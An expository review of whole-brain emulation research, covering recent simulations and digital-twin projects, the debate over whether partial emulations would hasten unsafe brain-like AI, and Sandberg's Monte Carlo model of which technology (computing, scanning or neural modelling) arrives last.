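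Modellers can already simulate a brain at human scale by simplifying the cells. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, estimating the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. The team tuned the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signals resembled those measured by a brain scanner, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. This match does not show that the connections between individual neurons are right. The model has no human skills and is mainly useful for testing computers and software.

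If cell models as simple as the fly model's, combined with real wiring, proved good enough to emulate a human brain, existing supercomputers might suffice, and only the brain scan would be missing. Developers would then achieve human emulation sooner than anyone who had planned for detailed cell models.

An average, or generic, brain combines data from many individuals. The 1986 worm map was assembled from five animals. Schons expects the first emulations of larger brains to be generic for the same reason: no single animal or person will supply enough data. A generic human brain would be technically close to a full emulation, but its developers would have to educate it from scratch.

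Averaging brains may also fail. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ even between worms of the same age and sex, and a mixture of two working circuits might not work. An average brain also has no track record, which is a drawback for a safety-minded group that could instead scan a volunteer with a long record of good judgement.

### Stanford's model trained on recordings

Training a model on recordings of brain activity does not require a full brain scan. Stanford University announced the largest attempt of this kind in November 2026. The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not said how much they are giving.

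Volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. A powerful MRI scanner will measure blood flow at a scale of about a millimetre. In separate sessions, wearable sensors will measure the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. The team will train an AI model on these data and test whether it can predict brain activity in conditions that were not in its training data.

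The scanner cannot see individual cells. The one cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have imaged in detail contains about 16,000 of them. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) hypothesises that a model might get round this limit if it has to match fine spatial detail, fine temporal detail and the volunteers' behaviour all at once. Its internal activity might then become more detailed than the recordings, rivalling what electrodes inside the brain would show.

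There is some evidence that training on recordings of individual cells works. One team trained a network on 900 minutes of activity from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. The network predicted responses to videos it had not seen, and its core could be reused for other mice. The Stanford hypothesis requires much more, because many different arrangements of neurons could produce the same blood-flow signal. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the result would be a simulation, however well it predicted. It might help test a later emulation, but it would not supply the missing wiring.

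A brain model can be called a "digital twin" even if it has little detail. An international team built one for each of 6,986 people in 2026, as the Chinese science news site 科学网 reported in *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* (2026). Each twin consists of 90 brain regions, so a single region represents hundreds of millions of neurons. The researchers used the twins to compare healthy ageing with dementia, but the twins cannot think or remember.

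Stanford's model could be useful in medicine, for example to test which treatment suits a patient. Advertisers and propagandists could also misuse it if it became good at predicting how a person responds to what they see and hear. The institute plans to release its models and code openly, so a safety-minded group would have no special control over them.

### Growing a brain without a scan

*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a LessWrong post, proposes simulating a human embryo and letting its brain grow inside the computer, which would require no scans of adult brains. The post opens by warning that it is very speculative and that its author has no expertise.

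Developers would first simulate the chemistry of proteins, check the results against experiments, and train an AI model to imitate the simulation using much less computation. They would use these protein models to simulate the structures inside cells, then repeat the process to get models of whole cells. Finally, they would let simulated cells divide, move and connect, starting with roundworms. They would check simulations of early human growth against scans of small pieces of foetal brain.

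The main argument is that simulating development from the start might not be much harder, because a useful emulation has to learn and so must already include the rules by which neurons form and lose connections. This seems too optimistic, because an adult brain adjusts wiring that already works, while an embryo has to build all of it. A small error early on could also spoil everything that grows later.

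Even if it worked, the result would be a newborn that somebody would have to raise. djbinder estimates that it would run at five times human speed, so reaching the age of 20 would take four years. Failed attempts might be people who suffer, and the post says that an unhappy simulated human could be as bad as a misaligned AI.

The author hopes that simulated people would be a safer starting point for superintelligence than language models trained by trial and reward. In the comments, a reader objects that such people could copy and alter themselves until they were no longer much like humans, and that beings who routinely delete copies might value life differently. The author replies that the simulated people should make no changes at first, and later alter one volunteer slightly while the others watch. The reader adds that a general pause on AI would halt the protein-modelling programs the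 plan depends on. The author would exempt those programs, but accepts that the plan could succeed only if work on superintelligence stopped for a long time, or if human-level AI did the engineering during a shorter pause.

The proposal is unlikely to work, but it shows what could happen if simulation matured without scanning. Developers would not need a warehouse of microscopes, and they would start from a human genome, which anyone can download. A group could lead only if it had better cell models or more computing power, and a rival who stole the cell models could grow its own simulated brains.

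### Warning for outsiders and practice for a leader

Scanning should give outsiders years of notice, because brain maps take a long time and a lot of equipment to make, and so far researchers have mostly published them. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the work as much as some expect, because many steps involve handling tissue and can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. A mouse project would probably need one large central facility. Zanichelli and colleagues worry that this would reduce the number of groups able to take part. It would also make the work easier for governments to notice, although they might see little of what went on inside.

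The notice would be harder to interpret than that suggests. The field has no standard tests for how good an emulation is, so outsiders have trouble telling a milestone from a publicity campaign. They have already heard that a fly has been "uploaded" and that thousands of people have digital twins. After enough claims like these, a real advance could be mistaken for another exaggeration. Some important advances also would not look impressive. A reliable way to predict function from structure might first appear in a paper about fish, yet it would remove one of the largest obstacles to emulating a person.

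The scanless route would give far less warning. A developer might simulate worms and embryos along the way but could keep those simulations private, and much of the preparatory work would look like ordinary drug research.

A group in the lead could use small animals to practice the technical side of safety, learning to check a copy against the original, protect the files and notice when a running emulation starts to drift. Mice would be better practice than flies because even genetically identical mice show stable differences in how anxious, curious and sociable they are. A group could measure the temperaments of several mice, scan them, and check whether each emulation kept the temperament of its original, including after months of running and many restarts.

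A mouse cannot pretend to be loyal, though, or agree to be copied and later change its mind, so a group could practise for those problems only on an emulated person.

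## Whether partial emulations would help unsafe AI first

A group that learned to emulate a mouse would know a good deal about how brains learn, and AI developers could use that knowledge to build brain-like AI. Several writers on AI safety consider brain-like AI more dangerous than either an emulated person or an AI designed from scratch. If they are right, a safety-minded group could do harm years before it emulated a human.

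### From benefit to hazard

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom counted this kind of spillover as a benefit, noting in their roadmap that engineers could use partial results in pattern recognition, AI and brain-computer interfaces. People who worried about AI also favored emulation. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) reports an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority of participants thought emulation was a safer route to general AI, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks.

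Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Summit were more cautious. They put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if AI designed from scratch came first, but they expected brain-like AI to arrive before emulation and advised against speeding up emulation technology. They used timing as a tiebreaker, since work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. They called this their best guess and acknowledged that their method of collecting opinions had many shortcomings. One participant in the post-Summit workshops later recalled that everyone there wished emulation could come first, but nobody could see how to get it without getting unsafe brain-like AI on the way.

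A reader of the workshop's report objected that a working model of a neuron doesn't show how to build brain-like AI, just as a transistor doesn't show how to build ordinary AI. Another reader replied that neurons, unlike transistors, have already evolved to build intelligence, and that the brain gives engineers a working example of how to connect them.

The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27* summarise Nick Bostrom's account of this worry in his 2014 book on superintelligence. He thought that people trying to build an emulation might end up with brain-like AI instead, and that this would probably be bad. Engineers usually have to know how a machine works to design it from the ground up, but if they copy pieces of a brain, they may get something that works without knowing why. Nobody would fully understand an emulation either, but it would at least start with a person's motives. *Superintelligence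 Reading Group 3*, which summarises an earlier chapter, notes that an AI built from a few key insights about brains might be very unlike a human.

Bostrom expected the stages to come in an unhelpful order, with brain-like AI first, then a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind, and a faithful copy last.

Bostrom also pointed out that a faithful emulation would not remove the danger from AI. Somebody would probably build more powerful AI later, so the world would go through two risky transitions instead of one. Emulated people might make the later transition safer, but he found it unclear whether that would outweigh the added risk of the earlier one.

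### The argument that emulation research does net harm

A critic writing on the forum LessWrong has turned this worry into a case against emulation research in general. The critic has no quarrel with emulations themselves. An emulated person could think fast, increase their own intelligence and perhaps prevent a disaster from unsafe AI, and the critic thinks the risks of that would probably be worth taking. The trouble is what researchers would produce along the way. The argument runs like this:

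1. Researchers cannot emulate a whole brain without first understanding parts of it.
2. Some of those parts would give AI developers algorithms they could use.
3. AI developers would take them.
4. Most emulation programmes that make real progress will stop after solving somewhere between 5% and 95% of the problems, so they will help AI developers without ever producing an emulation.

The critic argues that researchers will have to pass through partial stages because some features of the brain are much harder to study than others. These features differ in size, depth, speed and the computing power needed to model them. Scientific projects rarely produce nothing for 95% of their life and then everything at once, though one can imagine a scanning project that did. The critic also uses "partial emulation" more broadly than most authors do, to include an accurate long-term model of a single neuron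 and even the tools and knowledge needed to make one.

Partial emulations could be dangerous because a complete human emulation would be roughly as capable as a person, so a project close to finishing would already have reproduced much of what makes people capable. Suppose researchers have emulated a mouse and are moving on to larger animals. Somebody else could take the simulated mouse cortex, enlarge it many times over and train it the way developers train other AI. They could try this without understanding the cortex, and nothing in the training would lead the system to acquire human values.

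AI developers are good at finding uses for things like partial emulations, and some people are already looking. The critic points to Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding.

The critic rejects several ways around the problem. Researchers could use machine learning to fill in details they cannot measure, but training rewards whatever works, which is easier to find than what a human brain actually does. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then drift as its artificial learning rules took over. Researchers could instead copy only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out the slow changes that let it learn. That would reveal less, but the critic thinks a copy that stayed accurate for a minute would be about as useful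 as a large language model, which people already have. Copying a brain atom by atom, without trying to understand it, would require a scanner and a computer that nobody has.

A large project could also work in secret until it had a complete emulation. The critic doubts that it would succeed, partly because of what happened in AI safety research. By the critic's account, researchers who published their work sped up AI, while those who kept quiet were too isolated to solve the problem. Emulation is also a huge task that would take many people many years. Some would leave and take what they knew with them, and rivals could learn what to try just from hearing that a method worked.

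The critic claims no expertise in neuroscience and names several ways the argument could fail. Partial emulations might be harder for others to exploit than they seem. A copy of the brain's electrical activity might be easy to make and useful even if it couldn't learn. Some research, such as mapping, might do more for safety than for AI. Or another group might discover the dangerous algorithms before it finished building an AI with them. An emulation project would then have little left to give away, and racing to finish could make sense.

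### Copying cells without learning the algorithms

*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop that the Carboncopies Foundation held in March 2019. Randal Koene, the foundation's chairman, opened it by raising the possibility that emulation research could reveal the crucial insights behind a sudden, harmful jump in AI. Koene and Sandberg later discussed the question and concluded that it would not necessarily do so. Wiley, who was on the discussion panels, suggests this is because an emulation team has to reproduce the low-level workings of neurons and can do that without knowing what algorithms the neurons carry out.

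Today's AI gives this view some support. A defender of emulation research replied to the critic that developers can already read every signal inside a language model, but this has not given them a theory of intelligence. Access to every neuron in a simulated brain might reveal just as little.

This is a good answer to the fear that researchers will discover how thinking works. It is a much weaker answer to the mouse-cortex example, in which a developer copies the simulated tissue and trains it without understanding it. At the workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, raised the related danger that some highly capable emulations might not be quite human, and might even gain an advantage by giving up part of their humanity.

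An emulation team may also have to learn the brain's algorithms. An AI safety researcher who replied to the critic argues that copying without understanding is hopelessly slow. The researcher says the fastest modern computer could not simulate every transistor in the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time. A team short of computing power would have to find out which details it could drop, and the simplified model would be much closer to something an AI developer could use.

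How much a project reveals therefore depends partly on which technology matures first. If computing power is the bottleneck, the team has to understand more of what it copies, so its papers will probably be more useful to outsiders.

### Eth's comparison of three routes

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eth agrees with Bostrom that brain-like AI is the worst of the three main routes to general AI, but would prefer emulation to come first.

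| Route | What developers would need most | Eth's view of its safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI designed from scratch | AI research and computing power | In between: tidier, but someone has to specify human values |
| Brain-like AI | Computing power and a conceptual grasp of how brains work | Worst: messy to control, with no built-in compassion |
| Whole-brain emulation | More computing power, detailed neuroscience and tiny probes inside living brains | Best: keeps the values of the person scanned |

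Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve. As AI becomes more like a brain, it gets messier and harder to align with chosen values, so safety falls. Safety rises above its starting level only when the copy is close enough to the brain to have human values too. A project that stops short of full emulation could therefore leave the world worse off than no project at all, which is also the critic's conclusion.

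Eth thinks a finished emulation would be fairly safe because brains tolerate small errors, psychologists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies, and none of the billions of existing minds with human-level intelligence has taken over the world. In answer to Bostrom's point about two transitions, Eth argues that able and ethical emulated people would have a better chance than biological humans of building safe AI later. Eth admits that a competitive market might pick emulations for profit instead of ethics and push firms to neglect safety.

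Eth thinks speeding up emulation is good only if it does not raise the chance that brain-like AI comes first. Probes small enough to record what happens inside and between living neurons could, in Eth's view, meet that condition. Eth argues that an emulation probably needs such probes because much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells, while the builders of brain-like AI could invent substitutes for details they had not seen.

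The probes would also help brain-like AI overtake AI designed from scratch, but Eth expects this to matter less. Emulation and brain-like AI have similar requirements and should arrive close together, so a small speed-up could change which came first. Suppose, for example, that brain-like AI would arrive in 2060, emulation in 2062 and AI from scratch in 2080. If the probes made brain-like AI arrive three years earlier and emulation six years earlier, emulation would come in 2056, a year before brain-like AI.

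The result depends on emulation being a close second. If emulation would otherwise have arrived in 2075 and AI from scratch in 2058, the same probes would result in brain-like AI arriving first, in 2057, with emulation still 12 years behind. The critic expects a gap of this kind because nearly everything has to work for emulation to succeed, while brain-like AI needs only some of it, and this seems more plausible than a close race. Probes that could record living circuits as they learn would also give AI developers the information that brain maps lack, so they are an odd choice of safeguard.

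### What brain maps have given AI so far

Connectome research has contributed little to AI methods. Even the critic has the impression that few ideas have passed from brains to AI. Convolutional networks, long the standard way for computers to recognise images, did borrow loosely from studies of the visual cortex of cats. But those studies recorded single cells in the 1950s and 1960s, decades before anyone mapped a whole brain. AI has mostly helped connectomics, rather than the reverse.

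The critic attributes the lack of harm so far to neuroscience not having advanced enough to produce anything worth taking. That could be true, but then the lack of harm is not evidence against the argument. The published fly models are a better test because they are partial emulations that anyone can copy. The hobbyists' versions were entertaining demonstrations but did not improve AI. The models cannot learn, so they offer nothing to a developer looking for a new way for machines to learn.

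The safety researcher who gave the *Pong* example thinks most brain maps have the same limitation. A map records the brain at one moment, so at best it shows what an animal knows, not how it learns something new. Scientists have also already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so a complete map would add little for an AI developer. It might be much more useful for studying innate drives such as compassion, which could help people design AI with better motives. The brain has a few thousand small groups of neurons that handle such drives, and neuroscientists characterise about ten a year. At that rate, characterising them all would take centuries. The researcher still agrees with the critic that a project to emulate a whole human would probably do net harm.

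The danger is therefore unlikely to be spread evenly between 5% and 95%. An accurate account of how cortical synapses change as an animal learns could help AI developers a lot, while a map of a mouse brain or a model that cannot learn helps them little. Emulation researchers will need that account to make a useful human copy, and they may well have it long before they can scan a human brain.

This worry is smaller because AI has progressed rapidly without brain maps, and developers who already have working methods gain less from a new source of ideas. At the 2019 workshop, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and expected engineered systems to do better. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* goes further and argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work.

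The critic can reply that people who hope emulations will save the world usually assume an emulated person could do something important that AI cannot. If so, AI developers would want whatever gives the emulation that ability, and a partial emulation might supply it. Supporters could answer that an emulation's main advantage would be that people could trust it. A copy of someone with a long record of honesty might be worth having even if AI were smarter, and emulating only a piece of that person's cortex would not reproduce that honesty. But this is a more modest hope than having emulated people outthink everyone else.

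The worry grows again if governments stop or slow AI development. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* finds that most of the value of investing in emulation comes from worlds with a global moratorium on AI, which would give the technology time to mature. A moratorium would give emulation its best chance of success, but it would also make emulation most dangerous as a source of AI methods, because AI developers would be short of new ones and brain research might be a legal way to find them. The critic expects emulation research to weaken a pause for this reason.

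### What a leader could publish

A safety-minded group that published everything would help its rivals in emulation as well as AI developers, but publishing nothing would lose it a great deal of help. The fly map depended on outside laboratories and volunteers, and the field is so small that few groups could hire all the specialists they needed. Secrecy would also prevent outside checks like those critics gave Eon's fly, so if the project misjudged whether a copy had kept its template's values, nobody outside could catch the mistake.

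The group might do best to publish some results and withhold others. Tests of how closely a copy matches its original would help everyone's safety work and reveal little. Static maps look fairly safe to publish as far as AI is concerned, although they would help a rival emulation project. The group would have the most reason to withhold working rules for how synapses change during learning, and any method for turning a scan into a model that could learn. It could still ask a few trusted outsiders to check that work under an agreement not to share it. Eth would add that a group does more good by speeding up safeguards than by trying to slow everyone else down, since far fewer people work on safeguards.

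The critic would object that nobody can sort results this neatly in advance. Funders of AI safety research have backed projects that turned out to speed up AI, and a finding about synapses might look harmless until someone used it. Withholding results would also fail if someone stole the files. And if the group publicly demonstrated an emulated mouse that learned its way through a maze, rivals would know that the problem could be solved, even if the group kept all its code private.

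## Sandberg's model of which technology arrives last

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom guessed that computing power and money for large scanning facilities were the most likely bottlenecks for emulation. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how likely each possible bottleneck was. A Monte Carlo model handles unknown quantities by drawing random values for them, calculating the result, and repeating this many times. Sandberg simulated 100,000 futures and recorded when emulation arrived in each one and which required technology arrived last.

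### How one run works

Each run draws the following at random:

1. The level of detail that emulation needs. The draws centre on roughly level 5 of the roadmap's scale, which models voltages and ion channels, and typically stray by about one level. The level determines how many operations per second the computer must perform.
2. The project's computing budget, from $1 million to $1 billion. The draw is even on a logarithmic scale, so a budget of $1–10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
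3. The future growth of computing. The program resamples historical data on the price and speed of computers, so that some data points count twice and others not at all, and fits an S-shaped curve to the result. Sandberg chose an S-shape because physical limits must eventually slow the improvement.
4. The date of the first successful human brain scan. Serious research begins at some point in the 30 years after 2014, and scanning takes about another decade, with a standard deviation of ten years. Sandberg took the decade from projects like the sequencing of the human genome.
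5. The date when neural modelling is good enough. Work starts in the same year as scanning, but the standard deviation is 30 years because Sandberg considers this the hardest part to predict.

Let C be the required operations per second, B the budget, and M(t) the operations per second that a dollar buys in year t. Computing power is ready in the first year when

M(t) × B ≥ C

and emulation arrives when the slowest of the three technologies does:

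T = max(T_computing, T_scanning, T_modelling)

Suppose a run draws level 5, which needs 10²² operations per second, and a budget of $100 million. Computing is ready once a dollar buys 10¹⁴ operations per second. If this happens in 2060, while scanning succeeds in 2037 and neural modelling in 2050, computing power is the bottleneck and emulation arrives in 2060. If neural modelling had taken until 2070, emulation would have arrived in 2070 instead, and computers would have had ten extra years to improve. Faster progress in computing would not have changed that date, but it would have left more spare computing power when emulation arrived.

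### What the model predicted in 2014

The main version of Sandberg's model uses historical data that Koh and Magee published in 2006, and an appendix uses an older set from the economist William Nordhaus. A second appendix replaces the S-shaped curve with steady exponential growth.

| | Newer data, S-curve | Older data, S-curve | Exponential growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median arrival, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
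| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Computers never become good enough | 20% | 51% | Cannot happen |
| Computing power last | 56% | 32% | Usually |
| Neural modelling last | 35% | 51% | Seldom |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | Seldom |

The medians leave out the runs in which emulation never arrives. When those runs are included, the main version gives a 40% chance of emulation by 2064. The older data give a median five years earlier, 2059, but more than half of those runs fail, so the chance of emulation by then is only about 25%.

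Sandberg writes that using other data and curves does not change the conclusions drastically. This is true of the broad conclusion that emulation could go from very unlikely to politically important within a few decades, but not of the dates or the bottleneck. A different curve moves the median date by 51 years, and changing only the record of past computer prices makes neural modelling the most common bottleneck instead of computing power.

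Part of that reversal comes from how the runs are counted. With the older data, 51% of runs fail for lack of computing power, so the 32% in which computing comes last must be a share of the successful runs. If the main version's percentages are also shares of successful runs, then adding the failures back in shows that insufficient computing power delays or prevents emulation in about 65% of all runs with the newer data and 67% with the older. Neural modelling comes last in 28% and 25% of all runs, respectively, and scanning in 6% and 8%. Counted this way, the two versions are nearly identical and differ mainly in how often slow computing prevents emulation altogether. But anyone planning for a world with emulations needs the odds among successful runs, which depend heavily on the data.

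### If computing power comes last

Hanson had already ranked the three orders in *Bad Emulation Advance*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. IBM had just simulated a billion neurons joined by 10 trillion synapses, more than a cat has, on a supercomputer that took 500 seconds to compute 5 seconds of activity. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was spending at least $40 million on a brain-like chip. Hanson called this bad news because he wanted computing power to come last, and money for hardware made that less likely. The effect must have been tiny, since the computer industry was going to improve its chips anyway, but his ranking doesn't depend on its size.

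The main advantage of this order is that emulated animals would provide warning of human emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom described. Under the price trends in their roadmap, a project with a fixed budget could emulate a mouse 11 to 19 years before a human, a cat 6 to 10 years before, and a macaque 3 to 5 years before. A government that saw a working emulated mouse would have a decade or more to write laws before human emulation.

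The first human emulations would be few. In these runs, $1 million of computing buys at most one emulation, and only a thousandth of one if the project needed its full billion dollars. The first emulations might also be slow, because a team that accepted a tenth of human speed would need a tenth of the computing power and could start years earlier. Sandberg counts only emulations that run at human speed. Electricity could limit their number further, since most runs needed far more power per emulation than a living brain uses, and a few needed more than the world generates.

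Chip makers and the owners of large computers control the scarce input in this case, computing power, and they will sell or rent it to a rival as readily as to a safety-minded group. The group's lead therefore depends on how much it can spend. On the roadmap's trends, computing per dollar rises tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, so a group that outspends its nearest rival ten to one would reach the threshold about four to six years sooner. The rival can close the gap by raising money. Stealing the group's files would not help a rival that could not afford to run them.

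### If neural modelling comes last

Hanson considered this the worst order, because progress in understanding cells is erratic and a burst of insight could bring emulation with little notice. He expected it to create large inequalities in economic and military power between the competing teams, and between emulations and the workers they displaced. Sandberg adds that the public may have stopped paying attention to the field after decades in which nothing seemed to work.

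Computers would have kept improving in the meantime, creating a computing overhang. Sandberg calls this overhang "overshoot" and measures it as the number of emulations that $1 million can run when emulation first works. He picked $1 million because an emulation starts to compete with a human worker at roughly that price.

A group that finds the missing cell model when $1 million runs one emulation can run 20 workers on a $20 million computer budget, enough for a small research team. If it finds the model later, when $1 million runs 1,000 emulations, the same budget gives it 20,000 workers on the first day. After the early discovery, prices would have to fall a thousandfold before the same budget could run that many. The overhang removes the 11 to 19 years that this fall would take on the roadmap's trends, during which rivals, governments and ordinary workers could have adjusted.

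Cheaper computing also makes unsafe copies cheap to run. In the first case, a thief who steals the file needs a million-dollar computer to run one copy. In the second, one copy needs $1,000 of computing, which a hobbyist could afford. A leader with more money would still run more emulations than the thief, but the price of computers would no longer stop anyone from running one.

A group could also use the overhang to run emulations faster, if the hardware allowed it. Twenty million dollars might then buy 200 emulations at a hundred times human speed instead of 20,000 at normal speed. But at the present limit of about five times human speed, an overhang would mostly allow more copies.

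The most typical overhangs in Sandberg's results are below 1,000, but the top quarter reach several billion and the top tenth reach 10¹⁶. He is unsure how seriously to take the large values, and they deserve little weight. They arise when the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes very late, and some of the computing curves behind the model are physically impossible. The upper end of the model's 90% range for 2100 is 3 × 10⁵² instructions per second per dollar. According to one of Sandberg's footnotes, a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits per second, so a dollar would have to buy about 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit.

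Whoever makes the discovery controls the scarce input, knowledge. A rival cannot buy it on the open market, and extra money does not reliably produce it. Sandberg and Bostrom expected funding to speed up scanning and computing much more than neuroscience. But knowledge is very easy to copy. The fly's neuron model is two equations and a handful of constants, and a human version, though longer, might still fit on a memory stick. A departing employee could take it to a rival that already had its own scans and computers and could start running emulations almost at once. The leader's head start could last decades or end in a week, and the leader would have no good way to tell which.

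### If scanning comes last

In Hanson's middle-ranked scenario, scanning arrives last. Scanning improves fairly steadily, as computing does, but the scanning industry is small enough for one large investment to take everyone by surprise. Good cell models and cheap computers would already exist when the first scan was made, so there could be an overhang here too. Hanson imagined billions or even trillions of copies of the first person scanned. By the time a second or a hundredth person was ready, copies of the first few might already hold most of the jobs. The first team might gain great power unless it had agreed to share with others.

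A reply under the Overcoming Bias post, evidently by Hanson, adds that a population copied from one person could still be far from a world under a single authority. Copies can work for different employers and want different things. But they would share the original person's weaknesses, so if a safety-minded group misjudged the person it scanned, it would repeat the mistake in every copy.

The owner of the scanner controls both the scarce input and the finished file. A rival unwilling to steal the file would need its own scanner, and scanning a human brain would take a very large one. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a one-year scan with light microscopes, on tissue expanded to make its details visible, would need about 16,000 microscopes and at least 1,000 laboratory staff, and cost roughly $4 billion in total. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred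 research microscopes of this general kind each year, so a rival starting from nothing would be years behind.

The rival might steal the leader's file, which would give it the same template without scanning a brain itself. A reader of Hanson's post suggested another way round the scanner, asking why researchers who know how brain cells work couldn't run the model without a scan and raise it from infancy. As with the scanless proposal, the rival would then have to raise a newborn, which would be slow when the leader already has trained adults ready to copy. Of the three orders, scanning last probably gives the leader the firmest hold on its lead, provided it can keep the file secret.

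### Does a later breakthrough mean a sharper one?

Sandberg made a more general argument about timing four years before the model. His blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises a talk with Shulman, and their paper *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) sets out the argument at length. They were thinking mainly of AI designed from scratch. Some forecasters had argued that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would soon lead to human-level AI, which would then improve itself rapidly. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if good software took longer to arrive than good hardware.

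If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will probably need the biggest computer its developers can afford. They will have little left over for more copies, and the AI's influence can grow only as fast as computing does. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving beyond what the AI needs, so once the software works, its developers can immediately run many copies or very fast ones. An early transition should therefore be gradual because hardware limits it, while a late one, held back by software, should be abrupt. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth.

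He argued that software would probably develop slowly because some research has to be done in sequence, with each experiment depending on the result of the one before. As a result, 10,000 people working for a year may achieve less than 1,000 working for ten. He also thought an abrupt transition would be more dangerous, because whoever came first would gain so much that developers would be tempted to skimp on safety. He noted that the same overhang could occur with brain emulation if neuroscience stalled as software might.

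The 2014 model complicates this rule. In the main version, runs in which computing comes last tend to have later arrival dates, so many late arrivals are gradual. The exponential version has a median arrival date of 2115 and mostly small overhangs, the combination that Sandberg had found hard to defend. The earlier argument assumes that computing will keep improving on schedule, so that only software can cause a long delay, but in the model computing can also be late. The arrival date alone is therefore a poor guide to how abrupt the change will be. Abruptness depends on how long computers have been affordable while the other two technologies are missing, which an observer can estimate from current prices without predicting the date of the breakthrough.

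### What the model leaves out

Sandberg describes the results as mostly a combination of his own guesses and says readers should be very skeptical of them. More runs cannot improve those guesses, so the percentages from his 100,000 runs look more precise than they are. The weakest guess is the date for neural modelling. Sandberg points out that no one can compare an open-ended scientific problem with similar past projects until they know what kind of problem it is, and by then the comparison is too late to help.

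Sandberg draws the dates for scanning and neural modelling separately, apart from a shared starting year. In reality, progress in each would speed up the other. A comment on Overcoming Bias, evidently by Sandberg, says that early scans would give neuroscientists a lot of new data and a chance to make their names, though there might still be some problems that more people could not solve faster. Sandberg suggests adding this feedback to a later version of the model. This would probably reduce the number of runs in which neural modelling trails scanning by decades, which would eliminate some of the largest overhangs. The effect may be modest, since the wiring of the worm C. elegans has been available for forty years and there is still no convincing model of its neurons.

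The model's budget covers only computers. That was a reasonable simplification in 2014, but current estimates for scanning a human brain run from about $4 billion with light microscopes to $100 billion with electron microscopes, well above the largest computing budget that Sandberg allowed. A project could have a working scanning method and be unable to pay for its use. The model's 8% chance that scanning arrives last is therefore probably too low.

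Sandberg also ignored memory because he assumed computers would have enough of it many years before they were fast enough. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory is the harder requirement to meet for mammal-sized models. Computing could therefore still be the last technology to arrive, but because of memory rather than speed.

One figure in the paper may have the wrong unit. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS, which he equates roughly with modelling every protein. One MIPS is a million instructions per second, so this is 10³³ instructions per second, while the 2008 roadmap gives about 10²⁶ for that level. If the same error affected the calculation, the model would have greatly overestimated the computing power needed and made computing the bottleneck too often.

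### Which order looks likely now

Computing power has become the least likely of the three to arrive last. Schons estimates that a human-scale simulation with the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors. djbinder reaches a similar figure for more realistic neurons by allowing for shortcuts such as skipping idle synapses. He estimates the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2026. The whole stock could run about 2,000 emulations, and one per cent of it could run 20.

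This conclusion depends on how much detail emulation needs. In the roadmap's estimates, level 6, which adds the brain's metabolites, takes a thousand times as much processing as level 5. If emulation needs that much detail and the shortcuts save no more than they do now, all the world's AI chips together could run emulations of about two people, and computing could well be the bottleneck again.

Even at the lower level, emulation would be expensive today. Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year, so a million dollars would pay for 25 hours of one emulation. If emulation arrived 20 years from now and the roadmap's price trends held throughout, a million dollars would pay for between 4 and 700 emulations for a year. Those trends may well slow, but the estimate suggests an overhang much nearer to the worked example than to the billions in Sandberg's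 most extreme runs.

That leaves scanning and neural modelling, and djbinder is unsure which will take longer. One way to learn how neurons change would be to grow them in a dish, stimulate them, and preserve each one to read its chemical state. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion, more than the scan itself. Nobody knows how many are necessary.

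Neural modelling seems more likely than scanning to come last. Researchers can already image brain tissue in enough detail to trace its wiring, and a human scan mostly needs many more microscopes and better automation. They have no comparable method for tracking how synapses change over days. Detailed scanning destroys the tissue, so they cannot return to the same synapse a week later. Data on living brains are scarce, especially data on learning.

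In practice, though, a human scan would probably still have to come after the breakthrough in modelling. Few funders would spend billions of dollars scanning a human brain before the method had worked on a mouse, because the scan would destroy the brain and would be useless if it missed one important molecule. The discovery could come suddenly and leak quickly, as Hanson feared, and powerful enough computers would already exist. But the discoverers would then need a year or more to scan a human brain with many microscopes before they could run an emulation of a person. A rival that learned the method from the mouse work could start its own scan in that time, and the group with more microscopes might finish first.

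## Eckersley and Sandberg on research order, computer security and openness

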